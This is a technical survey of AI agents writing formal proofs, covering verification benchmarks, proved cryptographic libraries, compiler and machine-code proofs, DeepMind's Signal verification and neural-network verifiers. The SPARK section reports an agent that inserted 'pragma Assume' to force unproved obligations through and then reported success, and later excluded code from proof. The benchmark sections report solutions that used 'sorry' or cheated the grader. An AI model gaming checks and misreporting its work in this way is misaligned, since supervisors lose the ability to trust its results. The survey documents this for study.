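Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (a subset of Ada) pass their proof obligations to automatic solvers. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are interactive provers, in which a person or a model builds the proof from explicit steps.

| | Dafny, Verus, SPARK | Lean, Rocq, Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| What the author writes | Contracts, invariants and some intermediate assertions | Proof steps, or commands that search for them |
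| What it suits | Arithmetic, arrays and run-time errors | Almost any mathematics, including new logics for programs |
| How failure shows | An open obligation, sometimes with a counterexample, or a timeout | A rejected step and the goal that remains |
| What the proof relies on | A translation into formulas and a large solver | A small kernel that checks every step |

A proof obligation that stays open is hard to interpret, because the code may be wrong, a contract may be missing, the invariant may be too weak, or the statement may be true but too hard for the solver. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents writing SPARK code had to sort each failure into one of these categories before trying to fix it. Two true statements about the cryptographic code, one about byte indexing and the other about transposing an 8 × 8 block of bits, were too hard for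 the solvers, so the agents proved them in Isabelle.

Interactive provers give more precise feedback. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that returns the line where a proof failed, the error message and the goal still unproved. If an agent tries to derive "Q and P" from "P and Q" and cites P where it needs Q, the report shows that the goal is Q and the cited fact is P. Some proof commands run forever without raising an error, so Aria stops any command after 300 seconds.

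Interactive provers can also support logics for programs that automatic solvers handle poorly. One such logic is Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Using Claude Opus 4.7, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in Iris's four core modules in about 380 hours of model time. It proved 79.2% on the first attempt, and none needed more than 28 of the 30 allowed retries. People had already written the lemma statements, and the original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs, cut off network access, and report that the new proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line proofs. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from a part of Iris's algebra that nobody had yet ported to Lean. Rocq proofs for the same algebra already existed, so this result makes memorisation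 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

An interactive prover's smaller trusted base is an advantage because large solvers have a history of bugs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *ALGOVERI* that Lean is worth using even where models succeed more often in Dafny.

### What models can prove

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) was the first large-scale test of how often language models can write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. It contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Models usually had up to five attempts at each task. The paper reports that at least one of nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The Lean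 figures leave out some 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. When the team inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so about a quarter of the sampled successes proved something other than what the original task intended.

Many of these tasks were also easy. Zhao and colleagues chose 77 textbook algorithms, such as red-black trees and maximum flow, whose correctness depends on properties of a whole data structure. They wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages, so that a difference in scores could not come from easier tasks in one of them. A second language model then judged whether each verified program implemented the algorithm requested. Out of 77 tasks, the numbers solved were:

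| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 43 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, verified and the right algorithm | 31 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 38 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified and the right algorithm | 33 | 9 | 9 |

Gemini could revise its work 15 times and Codex 8 times, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Some verified programs were judged incorrect because they used commands such as "assume" or "sorry", which make the tool accept a statement without proof. The rest used a simpler algorithm than the task required. For example, one task required Union-Find, a structure that records which items belong to the same group, with a shortcut that speeds up later searches. A version without the shortcut gives the same answers more slowly. Its proof is still valid because the specification covers only the answers, not the speed.

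Gemini also failed differently in each language. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds, because the model has to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent lemmas and misapplied real ones.

Later results suggest that the low Lean scores reflected the models and the test conditions more than anything inherent in interactive proof. Bursuc and colleagues noted that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, whereas their models saw it only five times per task. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 1,007 competition problems in Rust. The best model had produced an accepted Verus proof on the first attempt for only 13.95% of them. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the code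 and specifications into Lean and had agents prove the resulting theorems. Every current frontier model they tried proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample. The sample is small, and an agent's result isn't comparable with a single attempt. The method also relies on the translation being correct. To test the translation, they ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original Rust program's.

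Models have improved fastest at filling in proofs for code that already exists. In DafnyBench, a model has to restore the invariants and assertions of 782 Dafny programs. The best single model solved about 68% in 2024 and 89% in 2025, and *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 725 programs, or 92.7%. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, DafnyBench measures local repairs to a proof. It doesn't fully test the repair of specifications or proofs that depend on a whole repository.

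Scores fall sharply when the agent must also write the specification. *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, gave agents 452 Python programs to turn into Lean programs with theorems and proofs. The best of three agents, Codex, scored 0.42 out of 1, followed by Claude Code at 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 at 0.23. The score is the geometric mean of five factors, two of which concern only the quality of the benchmark's own reference solution. Another factor, the share of the reference theorems that the agent's theorems cover, was at most 0.11 for every agent. The overall score can be much higher than the coverage, since a task with a coverage of 0.11 and perfect results on the other four factors would score 0.64. A language model judged the coverage, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of five people (0.70).

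### From single functions to whole repositories

Proofs about real software depend heavily on definitions written for a single project, while proofs of competition mathematics draw almost entirely on the standard library. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a set of 500 Lean proof obligations, therefore keeps each obligation inside its original repository.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean repositories with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent had 90 minutes per repository and succeeded only if it proved every specification. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting completed 27 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs, and 25 when it had to prove existing code correct. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and 10, respectively.

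GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. Its failures cluster within repositories. If they were independent, the agent would complete a repository of average size (63 specifications) about once in 5,000 tries. Of the 16 repositories it left unfinished, nine had more than ten unproved specifications. These specifications tend to depend on the same few missing invariants, so an agent that doesn't find those invariants fails on all of them.

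In the completed repositories, helper lemmas typically made up more than 70% of the proof text, and nearly every solution used at least one helper for several specifications. To see what made a specification hard, Ye and colleagues counted the layers of helpers its proof needed in a GPT-5.5 solution. When the agents wrote both code and proofs, the other runs proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper and 50.6% of those that needed four or more layers.

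Letting an agent write the code as well as the proof can help it prove more specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 of them. With the original algorithms fixed, the same agents had proved only 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient. Agents usually settled the code early, and when a proof got stuck, they kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

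Aria's perfect score on Iris is hard to compare with these results because its task was different. The Iris development had already divided the theory into thousands of lemmas, each with an exact statement, and this was the step at which the agents in Vero most often failed. Aria also had more time, averaging over three hours per file. The way a theory is divided also matters within Aria's results. Aria proved 90.3% of the 72 Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the 49 larger Rocq lemmas that cover the same algebra.

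### The SPARK library and the faults that survived proof

In July 2026, Philipp described security software much larger than a benchmark task, with 77,700 lines of Ada, mostly in the SPARK subset. GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool, proved all 49,280 of the software's proof obligations. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly all of the code, along with its contracts and proof annotations. A human supervisor chose among alternatives and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

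The number of obligations is a poor measure of what Philipp's agents proved. *Functional correctness* here means that the code computes what a mathematical model of its task requires. *Freedom from run-time errors* means only that the code never overflows a number, accesses an array out of bounds or reads a variable before it has a value, so an encryption routine that always returned zeros could meet that standard.

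| Part | What GNATprove established | Thousand lines | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Functional correctness for some algorithms, freedom from run-time errors for the rest | 33.1 | 34,820 |
| IKEv2 (key exchange for VPNs) | Freedom from run-time errors | 6.7 | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and a Matrix chat client | Freedom from run-time errors | 15.0 | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing, freedom from run-time errors for signature handling | 17.3 | 2,696 |
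| SSH transport | Freedom from run-time errors | 3.8 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | 1.8 | 5,039 |

The cryptographic library has proofs of functional correctness only for the hash functions SHA-2 and SHA-3, the cipher AES and the key-exchange function X25519. For the signature scheme Ed25519 and all the post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers, the proof covers just run-time errors, except that GNATprove also showed that a signature made with a new key passes verification in the signature scheme LMS/HSS. No proof covers the security of any protocol. A person wrote both the code and the contracts for the hash map, which makes up about 2% of the code but 10% of the obligations. Without the hash map, there are 44,241 obligations.

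Philipp estimates that using the agent reduced human labour by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one module, the post-quantum scheme FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to produce a comparable version proved free of run-time errors, while supervising the agent took about six hours. This is a factor of 40, or about 20 after allowing for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. A specialist might have been much faster than the junior developer, and neither version had a proof of functional correctness, so the comparison doesn't measure the labour such a proof would take.

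The agent's FrodoKEM code also contained a fault that no proof caught. Its encoding routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs checked for run-time errors, and using the wrong number of bits doesn't cause any. The code also passed the published tests for the smallest version, so the fault was found only when it failed the tests for the larger versions.

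The agent's SSH module had a similar fault. The SSH standard derives each session key by hashing, in order, the shared secret, a value called the exchange hash, a letter that identifies the key, and the session identifier. The agent's code put the letter before the exchange hash. GNATprove proved every obligation, because none of them concerned the order. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also succeeded, because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the fault, because both would have derived the same wrong keys. A contract for the key formula would have caught it only if the contract had the fields in the right order, and the agent, which also wrote the contracts, might have repeated the mistake.

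These proofs do not cover timing. A correct encryption routine can leak its key if its running time depends on the key, so Philipp added two measuring tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and required the agent's code to pass their checks. Passing is evidence that the code does not leak its key this way, but it does not prove it.

The agents also tried to get round the checker. While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, an agent that could not prove some obligations inserted "pragma Assume", which makes GNATprove take a statement as true, and then reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. Later the agent marked code in many places with "SPARK_Mode => Off", which excludes it from proof and so has much the same effect. Banning that setting completely would be wrong because some code, such as code that handles network connections, can't be written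 in SPARK, so limiting its use depends on the agent's instructions and on a person reading the code. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, Vero's automatic grader rejected about 14% as cheating.

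## Proving properties of existing source code and binaries

The agents in the previous section wrote contracts and invariants along with their code. Most software in use has neither, and sometimes an engineer has only the executable. A prover then needs a mathematical description of what the existing code does. There are four main ways to get one, and each adds something different to the trusted base:

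| Route | What the proof is about | What else must be right, besides the specification and the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the source into a prover's language | A mathematical version of the source | The translator and the compiler |
| Prove the machine code | The executable file | The model of the processor and operating system |
| Have a language model write the formal model | That model | The match between the model and the code |
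| Verify a protocol model and monitor the application | The protocol model | The monitor, and its reading of what the application does |

### Translating Rust into Lean

Aeneas is a tool that translates programs in the language Rust into functions for Lean and other provers. Take a Rust function that adds one sensor reading to a running total:

```rust
fn add(total: &mut i32, r: i32) { *total += r; }
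```

The "&mut" lets the function change the caller's variable in place. Lean's functions can't do that, so Aeneas produces a function that takes the old total and the reading and returns a new total, or a failure if the sum is too large for 32 bits. Without reasoning about memory, the engineer can then prove that this function never fails and preserves the earlier loop's invariant, given the same limits on the readings and their number.

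The translation can leave memory out because of Rust's rules. While "add" is using the total, the compiler guarantees that no other part of the program can read or change it. In C, a second pointer might refer to the same variable, and a translation like this one wouldn't account for that. The translation doesn't cover Rust's "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler doesn't enforce all of these guarantees.

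The Lean proof doesn't show that the translated function matches the Rust original, so engineers test whether it does. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a setup in which Lean runs the translated model on the same inputs as the Rust program, much as Serbanuta and colleagues did with their competition problems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production cryptographic code with either Aeneas or another translator, Hax. They take the specifications from existing Lean libraries and use two commercial AI provers to produce the proofs.

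An engineer can also add contracts to the source itself, which avoids translating it into a second language. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which adds Verus specifications and proofs to two Rust libraries in use, curve25519-dalek and chacha20, without changing their executable code. The proofs take hours once people have supplied the contracts and a fixed library of trusted definitions, axioms and arithmetic facts. For chacha20, the proofs cover only the portable version of the cipher. They don't cover the code that runs on machines that use one of the library's faster versions, which rely on special processor instructions.

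### SymCrypt, where the code keeps changing

Engineers keep rewriting SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, for example to exploit particular hardware, and the proofs must be updated to match. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the team derives a formal specification from an algorithm's published standard, uses Aeneas to derive a code model from the Rust, and proves in Lean that the two agree. A rewrite changes the code model but not the specification, which comes from the standard. Lean rejects any proof that no longer fits, which shows the team what to repair.

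AI agents now write most of these proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of proof. The estimated average cost was a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied widely with the algorithm and the model. The agents' proofs are wordier than human ones, but most are short. Proofs under 100 lines make up more than half of the text, and only 14 run past 500 lines. This should make maintenance easier, since engineers can often handle a change to one function by repairing a few short proofs.

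Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, has said that the team verifies code faster than it can write it. The cost estimate doesn't test that claim for rewrites, because it covers proofs made from scratch, not repairs to existing proofs.

### From source to executable

Proofs about source code apply to the running program only if the compiler preserved the program's meaning. Compilers can change it without having a bug. Suppose a caller distrusts the C function for absolute values and adds a safeguard:

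```c
y = abs(x);
if (y < 0) report_error();
```

Most processors return the same negative number for −2,147,483,648, and the safeguard would catch it. But the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens, infer that y is never negative, and delete the safeguard. A sound verifier for C therefore requires a proof that overflow cannot occur, as it did for the original contract.

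A proof about source code cannot rule out compiler bugs. Suppose the source divides a signed integer by 8, and the compiler replaces the division with a faster instruction that shifts the bits three places to the right. The results agree for every positive number, but for −1, division in C gives 0 and the shift gives −1. A correct compiler therefore adds 7 to negative numbers before shifting. If the compiler omits that step, the executable can give wrong results even though the proof about the source is valid.

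A *verified compiler* rules out such bugs with a single proof that covers every program it compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq. Their main theorem is that if compilation succeeds and the source has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code does only what the source allows. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. However, CompCert optimises less aggressively than mainstream compilers, and it can't be used for SymCrypt's Rust code because it doesn't compile Rust.

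*Translation validation* checks the compiler's output after each compilation instead of verifying the compiler itself. In the division example, the validator uses a solver to check whether the code before and after compilation gives different results for any 32-bit number. The solver can return −1 as a counterexample for the faulty shift, and can prove that the correct version gives the same result as the original for all 4,294,967,296 inputs. In 2013, the developers of seL4, a small verified operating-system core, used this method to connect their proof about its C code to the executable produced by GCC, an ordinary compiler.

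A validator can reject a correct compilation if the optimisation is too intricate to check, and the engineer then has to change the code or turn the optimisation off. A verified compiler avoids this problem, but its developers have to extend the proof whenever they add an optimisation. The two methods also combine well. CompCert assigns variables to processor registers with unverified code, then checks each assignment with a small validator that has been proven correct.

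### Proving the machine code

Engineers who reason about the executable don't have to trust a compiler. They need a model that defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, which they use to trace the program from one machine state to the next. At this level, the overflow in the absolute-value function has a defined, negative result, which they have to account for in the proof.

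Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that verifying binaries directly also shrinks the trusted base, because a processor's instructions are simpler to model completely than a programming language. However, the proofs are longer. Leip's team verified a program for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, together with the standard C library glibc, which does a lot of work before the program itself starts. For example, it compares text strings using a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, a smaller C library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on the simpler RISC-V processors. Anthropic and the company Theorem had already verified security properties of RISC-V binaries.

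The x86 proof covers every run of the program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. It assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, that the operating system grants requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. The theorem guarantees the specified ending only for runs that reach the main program, so it allows a crash during start-up. A program that always crashed there would satisfy that part of the theorem, which is the vacuity problem again, but one successful run is enough to show that this program does not.

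Each proof about machine code applies to one file. If an engineer edits a line or upgrades the compiler, the addresses and instructions change, and at least part of the proof has to be redone. SymCrypt's proofs need no rework after a compiler upgrade, because they assume that the compiler is correct.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied the machine-code method to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts: an agent that writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, a formal model of AArch64 (the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use), and a team of agents that search for proofs. This is a generate-and-check system, in which the agents propose proofs and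 Lean's kernel checks them.

The proofs concern two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people agree on a first secret key, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four kinds of property:

- *handshake secrecy*, meaning that an attacker cannot learn the key agreed in the handshake;
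- *authentication*, meaning that an attacker cannot pass off messages as someone else's;
- *forward secrecy*, meaning that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages;
- *post-compromise security*, meaning that once the attacker has lost access and the two sides have exchanged fresh keys, new messages are secret again.

What "cannot" means depends on the kind of proof. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption can be undone only with the right key, and lets the attacker combine messages in any way the rules permit. A *computational* proof allows any practical attack, including guessing, and shows that the chance of success is negligible if certain mathematical problems are hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover the handshake and the ratchet together, but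 only against attackers with ordinary computers. Protection against a future quantum computer rests on a separate symbolic proof of handshake secrecy. The protocol has never guaranteed that protection for authentication, which still depends on a classical assumption in PQXDH's published specification, according to Libnanews' *Signal*.

**Proof and trusted text.** The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to 1. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides the total into 1.2 million lines on the protocol and 5.3 million, or about four-fifths, on whether the machine code follows it.

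Lean checks the project's roughly 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them all, but someone does have to read the trusted part, which is fewer than 30,000 lines. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's announcement, which says that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the proof and flagged 1% of the codebase for closer human review. One percent of the Lean text would be about 65,000 lines, more than the whole trusted part.

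The trusted lines include the model of the processor, and Tom's Hardware reports that agents wrote its first version too. If the model gave one instruction the wrong effect, Lean could accept a false statement about the real program. An engineer can look for such errors by running the same instruction in the model and on a real chip and comparing the results. This is easier than testing a model of one particular application, and it also helps verify every later program on that processor.

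The team put two bugs, both fixed long ago, back into test versions of the binary. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than in the press reports that Schneier quotes, which say the system showed that these versions "could not be formally verified", because a proof attempt can also fail on correct code. The exercise was fault seeding with real faults, and it shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude these two. Both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so the exercise didn't test the computational ones, and two bugs are too few to estimate how many others the specifications would miss. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that it examined.

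The verified file is a small Linux command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover the rest of libsignal or the Signal apps on people's phones, which contain different executables. It also does not cover WhatsApp's encryption, which is a separate product, although ETV Bharat reported in its headline that the project proved it works. Every theorem would still be true if an app had extra code that copied messages after decryption. Tom's Hardware points this out, but in the same article it calls the proof "complete" and concludes that Signal is safe.

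The proofs also assume that each low-level cryptographic component satisfies a contract. Separate proofs exist for some components of this kind. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes a verified implementation of the key-exchange scheme ML-KEM, which Signal's developers built into the post-quantum part of the ratchet. Cryspen verified the source code in another prover, F\*. To replace an assumption in Lean with such a result, someone would have to show that the F\* contract implies the Lean one and that the compiler preserved it.

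Key generation is also excluded, although every property listed above depends on keys that an attacker cannot guess. Mistakes in key generation have been serious. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes how Debian, a Linux distribution, changed the OpenSSL library in a way that made its secret keys guessable.

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri made a broader claim, quoted by ETV Bharat, that nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a protocol by any method. Parts of Signal's code already had source-level proofs, including Cryspen's. A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the protocol and its Rust source using Aeneas. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs the project with Signal and the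 Beneficial AI Foundation (Lean FRO, 2026).

The AlphaProof Code work took four weeks, and most of the team's effort went into specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the paper's main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* repeats Chaudhuri's remark to *Wired* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software. The team has published its specifications and proofs, so outside cryptographers can check whether the 26,000 lines express the intended properties.

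### Models that are only loosely tied to the code

Both translation and machine-code proof need a tool or a model that covers the whole language or instruction set. Where none exists, an engineer can ask a language model to read the code and write a formal model of it. This approach is called *neuro-formal verification*, and its developers state that it is not guaranteed to be sound end to end. Even if the prover is sound, nothing proves that the formal model describes the code.

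For example, a language model might represent C integers as unbounded, as most textbooks treat whole numbers. A sound prover would then verify the absolute-value function's original contract even though the real code overflows on one input, and random tests comparing the model with the code would probably miss that input. The method is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the prover finds a counterexample in the model, the engineer can run the real code on it, and any failure is a real fault even if the model is inaccurate.

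Protocol designers often publish a description of their protocol, so an engineer can prove security properties of a model based on that description. The engineer can then attach a *monitor* to the real application, a program that compares what the application does with what the model permits. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) applies verification and monitoring to models of Signal and WhatsApp. Suppose the model allows each message key to encrypt only one message. If the monitor detects that the application has used a key twice, the proof no longer covers the application's behaviour, and the monitor can raise an alarm or stop the application.

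Monitoring doesn't require a proof about the application's code, so it is practical for a product like WhatsApp, whose source is not public. However, the monitor must have access to the right events. If it has access only to encrypted network traffic, it cannot determine which key the application used, but giving it access to the keys makes it a security risk. An alarm may mean only that the developers have updated the protocol and the model is out of date. If the monitor records every relevant event and interprets it correctly, a run without an alarm has stayed within the verified model. Later runs must still be monitored, because the method proves nothing about what the application will do.

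## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A network file is already a mathematical model of the component. It lists the weights and the operations that use them, so an engineer doesn't have to translate the network before proving something about it. The verifier has to show that every input in a chosen region gives a permitted output, which is hard mainly because of the number of cases it may have to consider.

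A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes:

```
z = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 0.5)
```

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6.

### Each unit as a choice between two cases

A ReLU unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs 0. As in the earlier example with three hidden units, each combination of active and inactive units makes the whole network a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear formula under linear constraints, then finds its largest value. The two units above give four combinations:

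| ReLU(z) | ReLU(z − 0.5) | Where this occurs | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | z ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5 | z | 0.5 |
| active | active | z ≥ 0.5 | 1 − z | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | nowhere | | |

The largest value is 0.5, so the property holds. But every extra unit doubles the number of combinations, and a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

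In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear programming and avoids listing every combination of ReLU cases. It allows a unit's output to differ from what ReLU requires, then repairs these differences one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit repeatedly. If the cases chosen for a few units already lead to a contradiction, Reluplex can discard every combination that includes those choices.

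Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can express the same choice. Let a be the output of the first unit, whose input z lies between −1 and 1, and add a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

```
a ≥ 0,   a ≥ z,   a ≤ d,   a ≤ z + 1 − d
```

If d is 1, these constraints force a to equal z and z to be at least 0. If d is 0, they force a to be 0 and z to be at most 0. A solver usually starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows outputs that the real unit cannot produce. It then fixes these variables to 0 or 1, one at a time. The constants in the constraints come from the range of z, so the engineer needs bounds on each unit's input first, and narrower bounds make the search faster.

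No known method is fast on every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the Reluplex paper with the proof that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a question about a network. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output counts the failures by adding up one such unit for each condition. The inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the network also needs a second output to rule out values such as 0.5. The formula x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The conditions can all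 hold together exactly when some input makes both outputs 0.

A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known method is. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 100 networks built in this way from formulas whose answers are known. The annual competition uses these networks to test the verifiers. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however, and many trained networks are much easier to verify.

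### Bounds from intervals and from straight lines

*Interval propagation* computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. In the example, z lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(z − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest y consistent with these ranges is 1 − 2·0 = 1, which is too high to prove the property.

This bound combines values that never occur together. The first unit outputs 1 only when z is 1, in which case the second outputs 0.5 and y is 0. Interval propagation ignores that both units depend on z, and the resulting imprecision accumulates in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced a tighter method with intervals for some inner layers of networks with 256 units per layer. The output bounds moved by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and up to 792 on a six-layer network.

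The tighter method was CROWN, which bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants. For a unit whose input runs from l (below 0) to u (above 0), the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. For ReLU(z), that line is (z + 1)/2, the same limit that the integer constraints give when d may be a fraction. The lower line passes through zero with a slope s, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The second unit has a minus sign in y, so an upper bound on y needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

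```
y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2s(z − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2s)·z + 0.5 + s
```

The right-hand side depends only on z, so its maximum for z between −1 and 1 is easy to find:

| Slope s | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5z + 0.5 | 1, at z = 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75, everywhere |
| 1 | −1.5z + 1.5 | 3, at z = −1 |

CROWN normally picks a slope of 0 for a unit whose input range extends further below zero than above it. The second unit's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so CROWN gives a bound of 1, no better than the interval bound. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes in small steps to lower the bound, much as training adjusts weights. The best slope here is 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.75. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor adjustment makes the result less precise but still sound.

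No choice of slope brings the bound below 0.75. At z = 0.5, the lines allow the first unit to output 0.75, though its actual output is 0.5, and the second to output 0. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with a line until the bound is a linear formula in the network's inputs.

### Branch-and-bound

Since 0.75 is above 0.6, a verifier that used only these bounds would have to answer "unknown". *Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into cases, computes new bounds for each, and continues splitting where the bounds are still too loose. One split on the sign of z is enough here:

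- If z ≤ 0, both units are inactive and y is 0.
- If z ≥ 0, the first unit's output is exactly z, so it needs no upper line. The bound becomes z − 2s(z − 0.5), and a slope of 0.5 reduces this to 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, so the verifier has proved the property without splitting the second unit. Avoiding splits matters far more on larger networks, because tight bounds can settle a case while most units are still undecided.

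A tool can also split the input region. Halving the range of x1 settles the half where x1 is at most 0.5, because z then cannot exceed 0.5 and neither can y. In the other half, the best linear bound is 0.67, so the tool has to halve the range of x2 as well, which makes three cases instead of two. Splitting works well when there are few inputs, but for a small colour image with 3,072 values, halving every range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

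α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool in recent competitions, combines adjustable slopes with branch-and-bound. It adds the conditions from earlier splits, such as z ≥ 0, to the bound through extra adjustable multipliers. This removes the need to solve a linear programme for each case, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample before attempting a proof. If the property in the example were y ≤ 0.4, a search could start at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.5, where y is 0.2, and follow the slope upwards until y passed 0.4. A search starting where x1 is less than x2 would have no slope to follow, because y is 0 throughout that half of the square. Verifiers therefore repeat the search from many starting points.

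How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how its function is written. A unit is *stable* if its input never changes sign within the region, and the verifier need not split it. ReluSplitter replaces stable units with unstable ones without changing what the network computes. For instance, it could replace a unit that always outputs a positive number t with c + ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t). This also equals t, but both of its units are unstable if c lies within the range of t. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition included networks altered by this tool because many older test problems had become too easy or were still too hard.

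### ACAS Xu

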